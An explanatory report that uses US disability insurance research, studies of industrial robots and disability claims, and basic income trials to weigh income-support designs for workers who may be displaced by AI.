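# What disability benefits and basic income trials show about supporting people displaced by AI

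## The question, the benefits and how their effects are measured

Income support is money a government pays to people who cannot earn enough from work. Most rich countries built their systems on the assumption that a healthy adult who loses a job will find another within months. They pay unemployed people for a limited time, require them to look for work, and keep long-term payments mainly for people who are old or whose health stops them working. Advanced AI could make that assumption wrong. If it removes many jobs and too few new ones appear, large numbers of healthy people will need income support for years, and governments will have to decide whom to pay and what to require in return.

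No country has run such a system. The nearest evidence comes from disability benefits, which already pay millions of people outside the labour market, and from trials that gave people cash without conditions.

### Where displacement stands in late 2026

Mass displacement has not happened. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers are hiring slowly but also laying off few people. They laid off 1.6 million workers in September, or 1% of payrolls, and new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record, as Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026).

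*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs that companies attributed to AI with other measures. The bank counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, a tiny part of all layoffs. But the count covers only announced cuts that companies blamed on AI, so it excludes jobs that are no longer advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. As of June, Goldman's model put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. The announced cuts also vary widely from month to month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May and 1,265 in October.

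The numbers are more worrying for people at the start of their careers. In an August 2026 study, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated an employment shortfall of about 19% among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI (described in Faisal, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, 2026). How much of this shortfall AI caused is still in dispute. The research group Equitable Growth, in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, considers the research on entry-level jobs inconclusive.

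*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims for unemployment benefit by how much of the claimant's old job a language model could speed up. Workers from the most exposed occupations filed 27.8% of claims in 2017–2019 and 30.3% in 2023–2025, but the researchers found no statistically significant rise statewide through May 2026. Claims rose and stayed higher among college graduates in exposed occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors. The researchers do not attribute this rise to AI alone, because technology firms were also cutting workers they had hired during the remote-work boom. The claims data also leave out graduates who have never been hired, since they cannot file a claim.

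Forecasters expect displacement to get worse. Goldman's economists think its effects will start to increase after 2027, and one of them, Joseph Briggs, estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. The US rate would have to more than double to reach 10%.

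### What the AI leaders propose

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recommends starting with measures that keep people in jobs, such as wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take lower-paid work, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, he expects governments to need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He names universal basic income as one mechanism and suggests paying for it through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He thinks people's need for meaning and purpose ultimately matters more than money, but he doubts that policy can meet that need directly.

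A framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, under the heading *Policy on the AI Exponential*, ties the stages to unemployment rates. At around 5%, the company favours wage insurance and training grants. At 10%, its priority is a larger unemployment benefit. It adds basic income, public investment funds and shared equity only for unprecedented unemployment, and says it is less certain about that stage.

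Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was for years the industry's best-known supporter of basic income and helped finance a large American cash trial. In spring 2026 he stepped back from basic income, and he now wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted by the newsletter writer Weeks. "Compute" means computing capacity, and Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, reports that Altman has suggested a "universal basic compute" as well as public funds. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April, includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. The company did not specify where the fund's money would come from, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, although Altman has elsewhere suggested a 2.5% levy on companies above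 a certain valuation. Semafor reports a version based on donated company shares and modelled partly on the Alaska Permanent Fund, the state oil fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. If the fund paid its returns to everyone in cash, with no conditions, it would still provide a basic income, though the amount would move with the markets.

Tesla CEO Elon Musk wants a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal cheque. In an April 2026 post quoted in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), he called this "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He argued that it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money. Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026) notes that Musk has said little else about how it would work.

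These sketches leave the hard choices open. Amodei's phrase about "a significant fraction" of workers, for instance, could describe a payment to everyone or only to people whom officials have judged to be displaced, and life under those two programmes would be very different.

### Three kinds of benefit

The benefits differ in who qualifies, what recipients must do, and what happens when they earn money. Disability benefits have two rows in the table because some payments replace earnings and others cover the extra costs of living with a disability.

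| Benefit | Who qualifies | What recipients must do | What happens when they earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit (US) | People laid off through no fault of their own, with enough recent earnings | Look for work and prove it | The payment shrinks with part-time pay and ends with a full-time job |
| Disability benefit replacing earnings | People whose health limits their work, usually with a work record or a low income as well | Prove the condition and go through reviews; in some countries, attend interviews or prepare for work | The payment falls, or stops altogether above an earnings limit |
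| Disability benefit for extra costs | People whose disability makes daily life more expensive or difficult | Prove the need and go through reviews | Usually nothing |
| Basic income | Everyone | Nothing | Nothing, though taxes on earnings may help pay for it |

American unemployment benefit suits short gaps between jobs. California pays up to half of a worker's previous weekly earnings, capped at $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks, so an ordinary claim pays at most $11,700. Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12 weeks. Freelancers and gig workers usually don't qualify, and neither do new graduates, who have no earnings record. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied.

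OpenAI's list proposes safety nets that expand automatically once disruption passes a set threshold. The United States has had something like this since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme adds 13 to 20 weeks of payments in states with high unemployment. But badly designed triggers have limited its effect, and Congress has instead passed nine temporary expansions. Automatic expansion may still be a sound idea, but how well it works depends heavily on the trigger.

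Disability benefits can last for decades, but only people whom an official judges unable to work can receive them. That judgment is hard to make for conditions such as back pain or depression, which vary from week to week and do not show up on a scan. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would pose a similar difficulty. Someone would have to decide whether a former copywriter is out of work because of AI, because of a recession or by choice, and Goldman's trouble counting AI layoffs suggests that the answer will often be unclear.

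Basic income has no eligibility test. The Basic Income Earth Network, the charity that published Knight's article, defines it as a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test (a rule that pays only people below some limit of income or savings) and no work requirement. Most trials have instead paid a guaranteed income, which also has no work requirement but goes only to a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that unconditional payments would suit AI displacement because nobody knows how many people will lose work or for how long, and because the payments don't depend on a work history. The drawback is that most of the money goes to people who still have jobs.

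### What a payment does to one person's budget

Economists want to know how each of these designs changes the amount people work. Suppose Ana has no job and could take a part-time one at $1,400 a month or a full-time one at $2,000, with her wages taxed at 10%. The table shows her monthly income after tax with no benefit, with a $1,200 benefit that stops entirely once she earns more than $1,500 (as some disability benefits do), and with an unconditional $1,200 benefit.

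| | No job | Part-time job | Full-time job |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benefit | $0 | $1,260 | $1,800 |
| Benefit with a cut-off | $1,200 | $2,460 | $1,800 |
| Unconditional payment | $1,200 | $2,460 | $3,000 |

The participation tax rate is the share of a new job's pay that a person loses to taxes and withdrawn benefits. With the cut-off, the full-time job raises Ana's income by only $600, so she loses $1,400 of her $2,000 pay, a rate of 70%. With the unconditional payment, she loses only the $200 in tax, a rate of 10%. The cut-off would also leave anyone already working part time $660 a month poorer if they moved to the full-time job.

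Compared with the top row, the unconditional payment in the bottom row makes Ana $1,200 richer whatever she does, and she still gains $1,800 by taking the full-time job. If she works less than she would have without the payment, that is an income effect, because she has more money and can take more time off. The substitution effect is the difference between the bottom row and the middle one. Ana has the same $1,200 in both when she has no job, but in the middle row she gains only $600 from full-time work. If she therefore stays at home, or keeps her earnings just under the limit, she is responding to the smaller gain from working.

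A benefit with a cut-off produces both effects at once, and someone who knows only that Ana is not working cannot tell them apart. Much of the argument about basic income depends on which effect is larger. If disability recipients work less mainly because of earnings limits, then removing the limits should reverse some of that reduction, and the fact that they work less is weak evidence against unconditional cash. If they work less mainly because they have the money, a basic income of similar size should have a similar effect.

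To compare payments of different sizes, researchers use the marginal propensity to earn, the change in earnings for each extra dollar of income that does not come from work. Suppose Ana already has the full-time job when the unconditional $1,200 starts, and she cuts her hours until her earnings fall by $240, to $1,760. Dividing −240 by 1,200 gives −0.2, so she earns 20 cents less for each extra dollar. The figure can be the same for a parent who now gets home before dinner and a worker who has given up, so good studies also track health, time use and wellbeing.

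### How researchers isolate the effect

People who receive a benefit often differ from people who do not in ways that affect work, so simply comparing the two groups is misleading. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which participants receive the money, which makes the groups alike on average at the start. If a later difference between them is too large to be due to chance, researchers can attribute it to the payment. In a natural experiment, a rule or accident outside the researchers' control sorts similar people into groups, much as random selection would.

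Disability claims are a good example because offices often assign them to decision-makers more or less at random, and some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient decision-maker and a strict one each handle 100 claims. The lenient one approves 60 and the strict one approves 50. Two years later, 30 of the lenient one's applicants have jobs, compared with 33 of the strict one's. With ten more awards, three fewer people are working, so an award lowers the chance of working by an estimated 30 percentage points. This estimate applies only to marginal applicants, whom a lenient decision-maker would approve and a strict one would refuse, and not to people so ill that any decision-maker would approve them. It also assumes that leniency affects applicants' later work only through the award.

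### Why neither body of evidence is a direct test

Disability benefits are the closest existing model of long-term support for people outside the labour market. They have run nationally for decades, with officials administering them and a suspicious public, and they show what happens when people must keep proving that they cannot work to keep their income. But recipients are ill or disabled, and poor health lowers both work and wellbeing whatever the payment does. A laid-off accountant in good health may respond quite differently. The nearest match to people displaced by AI is probably marginal applicants, who can often still do some work.

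Cash trials are closer than disability benefits to the support that displaced workers might receive, both in how the payment is designed and in that many participants are healthy. But the payments usually end after two or three years, and participants know this, so few would sensibly give up a career for them. Participants also live in economies where most people who want a job can find one, so the trials mostly measure whether people choose to work less, a choice that workers displaced by AI might not have.

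## Industrial robots and the American disability rolls

Factory automation is the closest past case of machines displacing workers while a disability benefit offered some of them another income. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that welds, assembles or moves parts without a human operator. American employers had less than half a robot per 1,000 workers in 1993 and more than two by 2014. Most of the new robots went to car plants, so the change heavily affected Michigan, Ohio and Indiana.

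Social Security Disability Insurance replaces part of the earnings of people whose health stops them from working and who have paid enough payroll tax. About 9 million people received it in 2022. Some economists have found that robots pushed workers onto the disability rolls, while others have found fewer claims in areas with more robots.

### Measuring robots place by place

Researchers measure the effect of robots by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. National figures cannot separate this effect from those of Chinese imports and the 2008 recession, which hit the same workers in the same years. Robot counts exist only for whole industries, so the researchers estimate each area's exposure. They multiply each industry's share of the area's jobs in 1990 by the number of robots the industry added nationally per 1,000 workers, then add up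 the results.

Suppose carmakers added 50 robots per 1,000 workers and food processors added 5. An area with 10% of its jobs in each industry has an exposure of 5 + 0.5, or 5.5 robots per 1,000 workers. An area with 1% of its jobs in cars and 10% in food has an exposure of 1. The job shares are from 1990, so they don't reflect the later effects of robots. The researchers also subtract the robots that an industry would have bought to keep pace with its growing output.

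American firms may buy robots when business is good, which is also when they hire, and this would hide job losses. The researchers therefore use only the part of each area's exposure that they can predict from robot adoption in European countries, weighted by the area's jobs in 1970. When welding robots improve, carmakers in France and Italy buy them regardless of business conditions in Ohio. European adoption is an instrument, a stand-in that should affect American workers only through American robots.

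Vu and Yin (2026), in *Automation and Disability*, trace about 96% of their estimate to the car industry. Studies using this method mostly compare car-making areas with other places, so they provide much less evidence about automation in hospitals or offices.

### Where the displaced workers went

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026), in *Robots and Non-Participation*, estimate that each additional robot displaced four workers from the labour force between 1993 and 2014. These people were neither working nor looking for work, so official statistics did not count them as unemployed. An earlier version, Lerch (2020), *Robots and Non-participation in the US*, put the number at two, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

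The whole increase came from men, and only about a tenth of it from men with degrees. Around 39% of those who left retired early. Another 25% relied on the income of a partner, parent or other household member, and 14% had earned wages within the past year and were probably living on savings. A further 10.5% went onto disability benefits, and nearly 8% enrolled in college.

How people left work depended heavily on their age. White graduates aged 25 to 34 mostly went back to university. Disability insurance was the main route out of work for white men aged 35 to 44, and it accounted for about a third of the exits among less-educated white men aged 35 to 54. From age 55, early retirement became the main route. Men under 35 rarely used disability insurance, mainly because they had not paid in for long enough.

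Some of the new claimants were probably in worse health. In areas with more robots, a growing share of white people without jobs reported poor health, while people in work reported no such decline. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, and more of the jobless white people in these areas said they could not afford to see a doctor. Because people seeking a benefit may exaggerate their symptoms, the researchers also checked hospital records and found that stays of more than a week for mental disorders became more common. But sick workers may also be the first to lose their jobs, and the data cannot rule out that some people used the benefit as permanent unemployment insurance.

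### Why applications fell where robots spread

*Automation and the Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance Applications*, by Taha, Nunley, Seals and colleagues, uses confidential records from 2005 to 2019 to study applications for disability insurance, including those that officials later refused. Applications fell with greater exposure to automation, most of all among people aged 35 to 54. The pattern held whether the researchers measured automation by robots or by the share of local jobs made up of routine tasks.

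In July 2026 the same group, with a new lead author, published a more detailed version, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026), which compared 557 commuting zones between 2004 and 2016. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered yearly applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. Applications fell by about 13 per 100,000 among people aged 55 to 64, and by about 17 among women of that age. Across the whole sample, this comes to roughly 35,000 fewer applications a year.

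The researchers estimated the cost of those missing applications using figures from the 2008 recession, when 41.8% of the extra applicants won an award. The expected cost of an application then was about $97,600 in benefits and Medicare, the public health insurance that comes with an award. On that basis, each year's missing applications would have cost $3.4 billion, or about $17,000 per robot. The $3.4 billion is the present value of payments that would have run for many years, not a yearly cash saving. Sampling error alone gives a range of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion, and nobody knows how many of the missing applicants would have won an award.

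These findings are compatible with those of Di Giacomo and Lerch, who study the people who left the labour force, whereas Altindag and colleagues count claims from everyone in the area. If robots displaced some workers but helped many others stay in work, more of the displaced could go onto benefits while total applications fell.

The two studies also cover different years, which may matter more. Altindag and colleagues find that robots lowered local employment between 2004 and 2007, had almost no effect around the recession and raised it after 2010. Applications followed a similar path, with no significant fall in data that stop in 2013 but a clear one in data that run to 2015 or later. So the effect of robots on claims seems to depend on what happens to local jobs.

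Two findings weaken that explanation. If early robots had pushed many people onto benefits, applications should have risen faster in car-making areas between 1994 and 2003. The researchers found no significant difference, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise. Vu and Yin still find job losses among disabled people when they limit their data to 2000–2019, which fits poorly with a recovery after 2010.

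### How weak demand raises claims without worse health

The best-known account of the link between jobs and disability claims is David Autor and Mark Duggan's 2003 paper, *The Rise in the Disability Rolls and the Decline in Unemployment*. As Vu and Yin summarise it, applications for disability insurance rose in states where employment shrank. The reasoning starts from the fact that many people with health problems work as long as work pays enough.

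Suppose Ray is 50, has a bad back and earns $2,400 a month in a warehouse. He might qualify for a disability benefit of $1,250 a month, about the average. But he would have to give up most of his wage while he waited for a decision, and around 2011 a case that went to a judge took more than two years on average, so he keeps working. Then the warehouse closes, and the only job he can find pays $1,400 a month and is just as hard on his back. His health has not changed, but he would now give up very little by applying.

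Ray's back problem is real, so he doesn't have to lie, but he would have kept working if the warehouse had stayed open. Once he stops looking for a job, he is no longer counted as unemployed. A low unemployment rate, like the current American one, can therefore hide some displacement.

The record since 2008 mostly supports the account. The recession brought nearly a million extra applications. Enrolment has fallen since 2013, and Deshpande, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Historical Rise and Recent Decline in Social Security Disability Insurance*, attribute most of the fall to fewer people applying. Men with low or middling skills account for a disproportionate share of the fall, because they became more likely to work and less likely to apply. Their causal analysis points to better job opportunities for less-skilled men as a key reason. Some evidence is contrary, however.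 Mueller and colleagues (2016) found no sign that people applied for disability insurance because their unemployment benefits had run out during the recession.

Economists also disagree about whether disability benefits cause falling employment or result from it. In a review quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney rank trade and robots as the most important causes of the decline and give disability insurance a smaller role. The *Should-Read* commentator questions whether disability belongs on the list of causes at all. If Autor and Duggan are right, job losses caused at least part of the rise in claims.

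### Ageing, looser rules and safer workplaces

Deshpande and colleagues found that changes in the make-up of the population contributed very little to the decline in the disability rolls since 2013. Application rates fell within demographic groups. The ageing of the large baby-boom generation could have raised the rolls, because older people claim more often, and then lowered them as its members moved onto retirement pensions.

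Critics of the programme put more weight on its rules. Speakers on a panel reported by the think tank AEI blamed much of the growth in disability programmes on wider eligibility and on decisions based on subjective conditions such as pain and mental illness. Federal rules apply nationwide, so they cannot by themselves explain why claims changed more in car-making areas than elsewhere. But a weak job market can lead to claims only if the rules allow them, and Ray can apply only because back pain is covered. Deshpande and colleagues find that lower award rates played a smaller part in the recent decline, and their evidence goes against the popular idea that tougher appeals put people off applying.

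Safer workplaces are a stronger rival explanation for the falling applications. Robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks. Taha and colleagues review a study by Gihleb and colleagues that linked a typical increase in robot use to about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. In South Korea, a study by Hyejin Kim found that robots reduced claims for workplace injuries, especially injuries causing permanent disability. Compensation there is almost automatic after an injury, so the fall probably reflects fewer injuries and not just fewer people choosing to claim. Norwegian evidence, however, shows more sick leave in manufacturing after robots arrived.

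Safer work probably explains part of the American decline. Altindag and colleagues cannot separate its effect from that of better job prospects, because both would help older workers most. The timing favours job prospects as the explanation, since applications fell only once employment had stopped falling. However, safer work could also explain the delay, because lighter work could take years to improve people's health.

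### Workers who were already disabled

Vu and Yin estimate that robot adoption between 1993 and 2014 also lowered the employment rate, by 3.4 percentage points among disabled people and 3.7 points among others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But only about 36% of disabled people had jobs in 1990, compared with 70% of others, so disabled people lost a larger share of their employment, nearly 10% compared with about 5%.

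The effect also varied widely by impairment. Employment fell by 5.5 points among people with serious difficulty seeing or hearing and by 2.3 points among people with difficulty walking. For people with difficulty concentrating, remembering or making decisions, the estimate was under one point and not statistically significant. Vu and Yin think the effects differed because people with sensory impairments were concentrated in machine operation and assembly work, which robots replaced.

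A degree protected disabled workers less than it protected others. Among people without disabilities, graduates lost about a third as much employment as non-graduates, but among disabled people, graduates lost almost four-fifths as much. The surveys sampled different people each time, so some of the fall in disabled people's employment may reflect people who lost a job and only later began to report a disability.

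### If AI displaces office workers

Office automation would probably lack the safety benefit that may have held down disability claims in factories, because few office workers injure themselves lifting or welding. If AI lowers demand for their work, the mechanism that Autor and Duggan describe would operate with little to offset it.

The new claims would probably be based more on depression, anxiety and chronic pain than on damaged joints, so officials would have more hard judgments to make. Job loss can cause or worsen mental illness, and hospital records from areas with many robots suggest that it did. Taha and colleagues also cite French and Australian research linking the risk of automation to poorer mental health, though the Australian effect was small.

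Office workers might still be slower to apply for disability benefits than factory workers were. The average benefit is about $15,000 a year, far below most office salaries, and many graduates could take a lower-paid job that still pays more than the benefit. That would change if AI also removed those lower-paid jobs. The evidence on routine work, which includes much clerical work, is mixed. Norwegians in the most routine occupations in 2003 were more likely to be on a disability pension by 2019, but in the United States, applications fell more in areas with more routine jobs.

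Disabled office workers could face a different pattern of risk from the one robots produced. Robots had little effect on people with cognitive difficulties, but AI may be able to do the jobs that protected them.

Disability insurance would also miss many of the people who needed help. The young graduates who now seem most exposed to AI have rarely paid in for long enough to claim. If displaced office workers followed the same pattern as the men who stopped working in robot-heavy areas, every million who left the workforce would add only about 105,000 people to the disability rolls. Most of those men retired early or relied on a relative's income. A 30-year-old cannot retire early, and a partner who also works in an office may be at risk from the same technology.

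## American disability insurance: how an award changes work, income and health

Losing a job can push someone like Ray, the warehouse worker with a bad back, to apply for Social Security Disability Insurance. If he wins an award, he may work less than he could have. The money itself could cause this, and so could the program's rules, which make working risky at almost every stage of a claim.

### From the claim to the first payment

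Applicants first need a work record. According to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet*, workers receive one work credit for each $1,890 they earn in 2026. They can earn up to four credits a year. Most applicants need 40 credits, including 20 from the past ten years, though younger people need fewer.

Applicants must also be unable to do "substantial gainful activity" because of a condition that will last at least a year or end in death. The agency ordinarily treats anyone who earns more than $1,690 a month, or $2,830 if they are blind, as able to work.

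A local Social Security office turns away people who lack the credits or earn too much, and it sends the other claims to a state office. There an examiner, who has no medical training but can consult a doctor, refuses claims for mild or temporary conditions and approves those that match an official list of severe impairments. For the remaining claims, the examiner asks whether the claimant could still do any of their past jobs and, if not, whether they could do any other job in the national economy, given their age, education and experience. The standard loosens at 45, 50 and 55, so a claimant has a better chance at 50 than at 49. People who could do such a job don't qualify just because no one would hire them or because there is a shortage of jobs.

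In the 2026 fiscal year up to June, the Social Security Administration took an average of 195 days to make a first decision. A refused applicant has 60 days to ask for a review by a second examiner, which takes around six months, according to AARP, the association for older Americans. Most of these requests fail. The applicant then has another 60 days to request a hearing before a judge, which takes 266 days on average. The three stages take about 21 months in total, even for someone who files each appeal immediately. The agency describes the hearing wait as a historic low, and it has cut the backlog of first claims from nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000.

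Many people who are refused disability insurance win it on appeal. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013), in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, followed 2.2 million people whose claims received a first decision in 2005 or 2006. Examiners approved about a third of them at first, but almost two-thirds eventually won an award. About three-quarters of those who appealed to a judge got the benefit in the end. However, they had to keep their earnings below the limit while their claims were pending.

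The average disabled worker now receives $1,630 a month, up from $1,197 in 2017. Payments will rise by 3.6% in January 2027, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). Applicants must spend five months out of work or below the earnings limit before payments can start, and Medicare starts later than the payments.

### What happens when a recipient goes back to work

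Recipients can try out a job for nine months within a five-year period and keep the full benefit, however much they earn. Any month in which they earn more than $1,210 counts as one of the nine. A three-month grace period follows. For the next three years, the benefit stops in any month when they earn more than the $1,690 limit and resumes when their earnings fall below it.

Suppose Ray wins a benefit of $1,250 a month and then takes the part-time job that pays $1,400. He keeps the whole benefit, so he has $2,650 a month before tax. Then his old employer reopens the warehouse and offers him his job back at $2,400. If he took it, he would lose the entire benefit once his trial and grace months ran out, and would have $250 a month less than he does with the part-time job. He would gain from full-time work only if it paid more than $2,650.

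Few people leave the programme for work. Of the benefits that ended in 2009, 54% turned into retirement pensions and 35% ended because the recipient died. Only 8% ended because the recipient no longer qualified. About three in five of those recipients earned too much, and the rest failed a medical review.

### Comparing lenient and strict examiners

Maestas and colleagues estimated how an award changes work by comparing applicants who got lenient examiners with applicants who got strict ones. The strictest 1% of examiners approved fewer than 17% of claims at the first decision, and the most lenient 1% approved more than 64%. In most cases, a computer gave the next claim to the next available examiner.

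Some offices, however, sent terminal cases to specialists or gave trainees only certain types of condition, so the researchers compared applicants at the same office with the same type of condition. They also measured each examiner's leniency from that examiner's other cases, so that an applicant's own health could not affect the measure.

Because applicants can appeal, a strict first decision often doesn't change whether they get the benefit. Among claims decided in 2006, a first-decision approval rate 10 percentage points higher raised the share of applicants who ever got the benefit by only 2.43 points and lowered the share working two years later by 0.69 points. Dividing 0.69 by 2.43 gives 0.28, so an award reduced employment by 28 percentage points among marginal applicants, those whose award depended on how strict the first decision was.

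The study counts anyone who earned at least $1,000 in a year as employed, so some of this lost work was very part-time. The share of people earning above the programme's limit fell by 18 to 19 points, and average earnings fell by $3,800 to $4,600 a year. Even without the benefit, these applicants would have earned only a quarter to a half of what they earned before applying. A study of judges by Eric French and Jae Song found a similar fall in employment of 26 points.

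The effect also shrank over time, to 16 points after four years among people with 2005 decisions. The 2008 recession may have contributed by reducing the jobs available to refused applicants, although the researchers found no clear difference between states with high and low unemployment. Another possibility is that many refused applicants found jobs but could not keep them. If so, a study that stopped after two years would overstate how much an award reduces work in the long run.

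### Why the average recipient is different

Marginal applicants made up only 23% of all applicants. Another 57% would eventually have won an award whichever examiner they got, and 20% would never have won one. Excluding the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners lowers the marginal share to about 11%.

Marginal applicants were 43% more likely than applicants in general to have a mental disorder, and 22% more likely to have had very low earnings. They were also more likely to be under 30 or over 60. An award lowered employment by 37 percentage points among people with mental disorders, compared with 17 points among people with muscle, joint and back problems. If displaced office workers claimed mainly for depression and anxiety, their awards might reduce work more than Ray's would.

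The effect of an award on work depended even more on the severity of the condition than on its type. An award had no detectable effect on employment among the sickest marginal applicants, but lowered it by more than 50 percentage points among the least sick. People whom every examiner would approve are generally sicker than any marginal applicant, so an award probably has very little effect on whether they work.

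Only about 12% of new recipients owed their award to the examiner they happened to get. If an award lowered employment by 28 percentage points in that group and had no effect on anyone else, employment among all new recipients would fall by about 3 points. The true fall could be larger, since the study cannot measure the effect on people whom every examiner would approve. But applying the 28-point estimate to the whole programme assumes that its sickest recipients could work as much as its healthiest.

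The larger figure is still the right one for judging a rule change, because a government that loosened the medical test to admit more displaced workers would mostly add people near the margin of eligibility.

### How waiting reduces later work

The wait for a decision itself harms applicants' job prospects, because they lose practice and contacts while out of work and employers may be wary of the gap. Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2015) measured this effect in *Does Delay Cause Decay?* by comparing applicants whose examiners worked at different speeds. Applicants could not choose a fast examiner, so differences in their later work should reflect the delay.

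Waiting an extra 2.1 months for the first decision lowered the share of applicants who later earned above the programme's limit by 0.36 percentage points (3.5%) and reduced applicants' long-run earnings by $178 a year (5.1%). The losses lasted for years and occurred mainly among people who won an award at the first decision. The extra wait somewhat reduced these people's ability to work without bringing them any gain.

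Delay also distorts the comparison between lenient and strict examiners. Applicants refused by a strict examiner often appeal, and those appeals keep them out of work for more than 15 further months on average. The wait lowers their later employment, so an award seems to reduce employment less than it does. Autor and colleagues estimate that the true effect of an award is at least 50% larger than earlier studies found. When they include the effect of delay, they estimate that the application process as a whole lowers marginal applicants' employment by twice as much as those studies suggested.

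Much of the extra loss comes from making people prove for months or years that they cannot work. That is a flaw in the programme's design, not evidence that paying people does twice the harm. A payment that started at once and had no medical test would avoid this part of the loss.

### Fewer bankruptcies, foreclosures and deaths

Most research on disability insurance has measured lost work. Deshpande, Gross and Su looked for benefits to weigh against that loss in *Disability and Distress* (2019), linking claims to public records of bankruptcies and home sales. Their data cover both Social Security Disability Insurance and Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for disabled people with low incomes and few savings.

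The researchers compared applicants just above the ages of 50 and 55 with applicants just below those ages, who faced a stricter test. Comparing the same people before and after a claim would be misleading, because people tend to apply when their finances are at their worst, and their finances then improve even if the examiner refuses them.

| Event within three years of the decision | Effect of an award at the first decision | Relative change |
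|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | −0.81 points | −30% |
| Foreclosure, among homeowners | −1.7 points | −30% |
| Selling a home, among homeowners | −2.5 points | −20% |
| Buying a home | +0.86 points | +20% |

Evictions probably fell too, but that estimate is imprecise. Most applicants never go bankrupt or lose a home, so these effects involve a small number of people in severe trouble. Less extreme hardship, such as skipped meals or an unheated flat, does not show up in the records. Part of the improvement may come from health insurance, which a cash payment alone would not provide.

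The researchers also compared the gain with the lost earnings. An award at the first decision lowered earnings by about $3,300 over three years. Preventing foreclosures protected the value of nearby homes by roughly $2,400 per award, or about 70% of the lost earnings. Neither figure includes the value to recipients of keeping their own homes.

Gelber, Moore, Pei and Strand, in *Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (2023), found that larger payments reduced deaths among recipients with low past earnings, but found no reliable effect among higher earners. They used the benefit formula, which replaces 90% of a first slice of a worker's average past earnings, 32% of a second slice and 15% of the rest. People just above and just below a boundary between slices are much alike, but the benefit grows more slowly with past earnings above it. If the relationship between past earnings and the death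 rate also changes at the boundary, the size of the payment is the likely reason.

### How much of the lost work comes from the money

Three members of the same team, Gelber, Moore and Strand, had already used the benefit formula to study work. *The Effect of Disability Insurance Payments on Beneficiaries' Earnings* (2017) estimated that each extra dollar of benefit lowered a recipient's earnings by 20 cents, and that each extra $1,000 a year lowered the employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This is an income effect, because the people compared faced the same earnings limit and differed only in how much they received.

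The income effect is large enough to explain most of the fall in work. In 2010 the average benefit was $1,129 a month, or about $13,500 a year. If each dollar of benefits lowers earnings by 20 cents, a payment of that size would lower earnings by about $2,700 a year, which is roughly 60% to 70% of the fall that Maestas and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because marginal applicants tend to have low past earnings and therefore smaller benefits, and a rate estimated from small differences in benefits may not hold for a whole benefit. But Gelber and colleagues also conclude that the income effect accounts for a majority of the lost earnings.

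A basic income of similar size would therefore probably reduce work among similar people too. Healthy people may respond less, because many disabled people find work painful or exhausting and so have more reason to cut their hours when they can afford to.

The rest of the lost work comes from features that a basic income would not have. With a basic income, Ray could keep a part-time job while he looked for a better one, without worrying that his wages would disqualify him. He could go back to the warehouse at $2,400 a month and keep the whole payment, which would give him $3,650 a month before tax instead of $2,400. If his back gave out again, he would not have to reapply and wait for another decision.

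### Letting recipients keep more of their earnings

The Benefit Offset National Demonstration tested whether a gentler earnings rule would bring recipients back to work. The Social Security Administration randomly selected recipients and, instead of stopping their whole benefit once they earned more than the limit, reduced it by $1 for every $2 above the limit. At today's amounts, Ray would earn $710 over the limit at his warehouse job and lose $355 of his benefit, leaving him with $3,295 a month in total.

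The new rule did not raise average earnings, but it increased benefit payments because people who already earned above the limit now kept part of their benefit. In The Hill's *It's time to rethink disability and work policy*, the retired federal economist David Weaver writes that none of the agency's randomised trials has found that financial incentives in the benefit rules affect earnings. Weaver attributes this to poor health. Nearly three in five recipients have difficulty walking three blocks, compared with about 3% of working-age adults in general, and 46% report frequent depression or anxiety, compared with about 6%.

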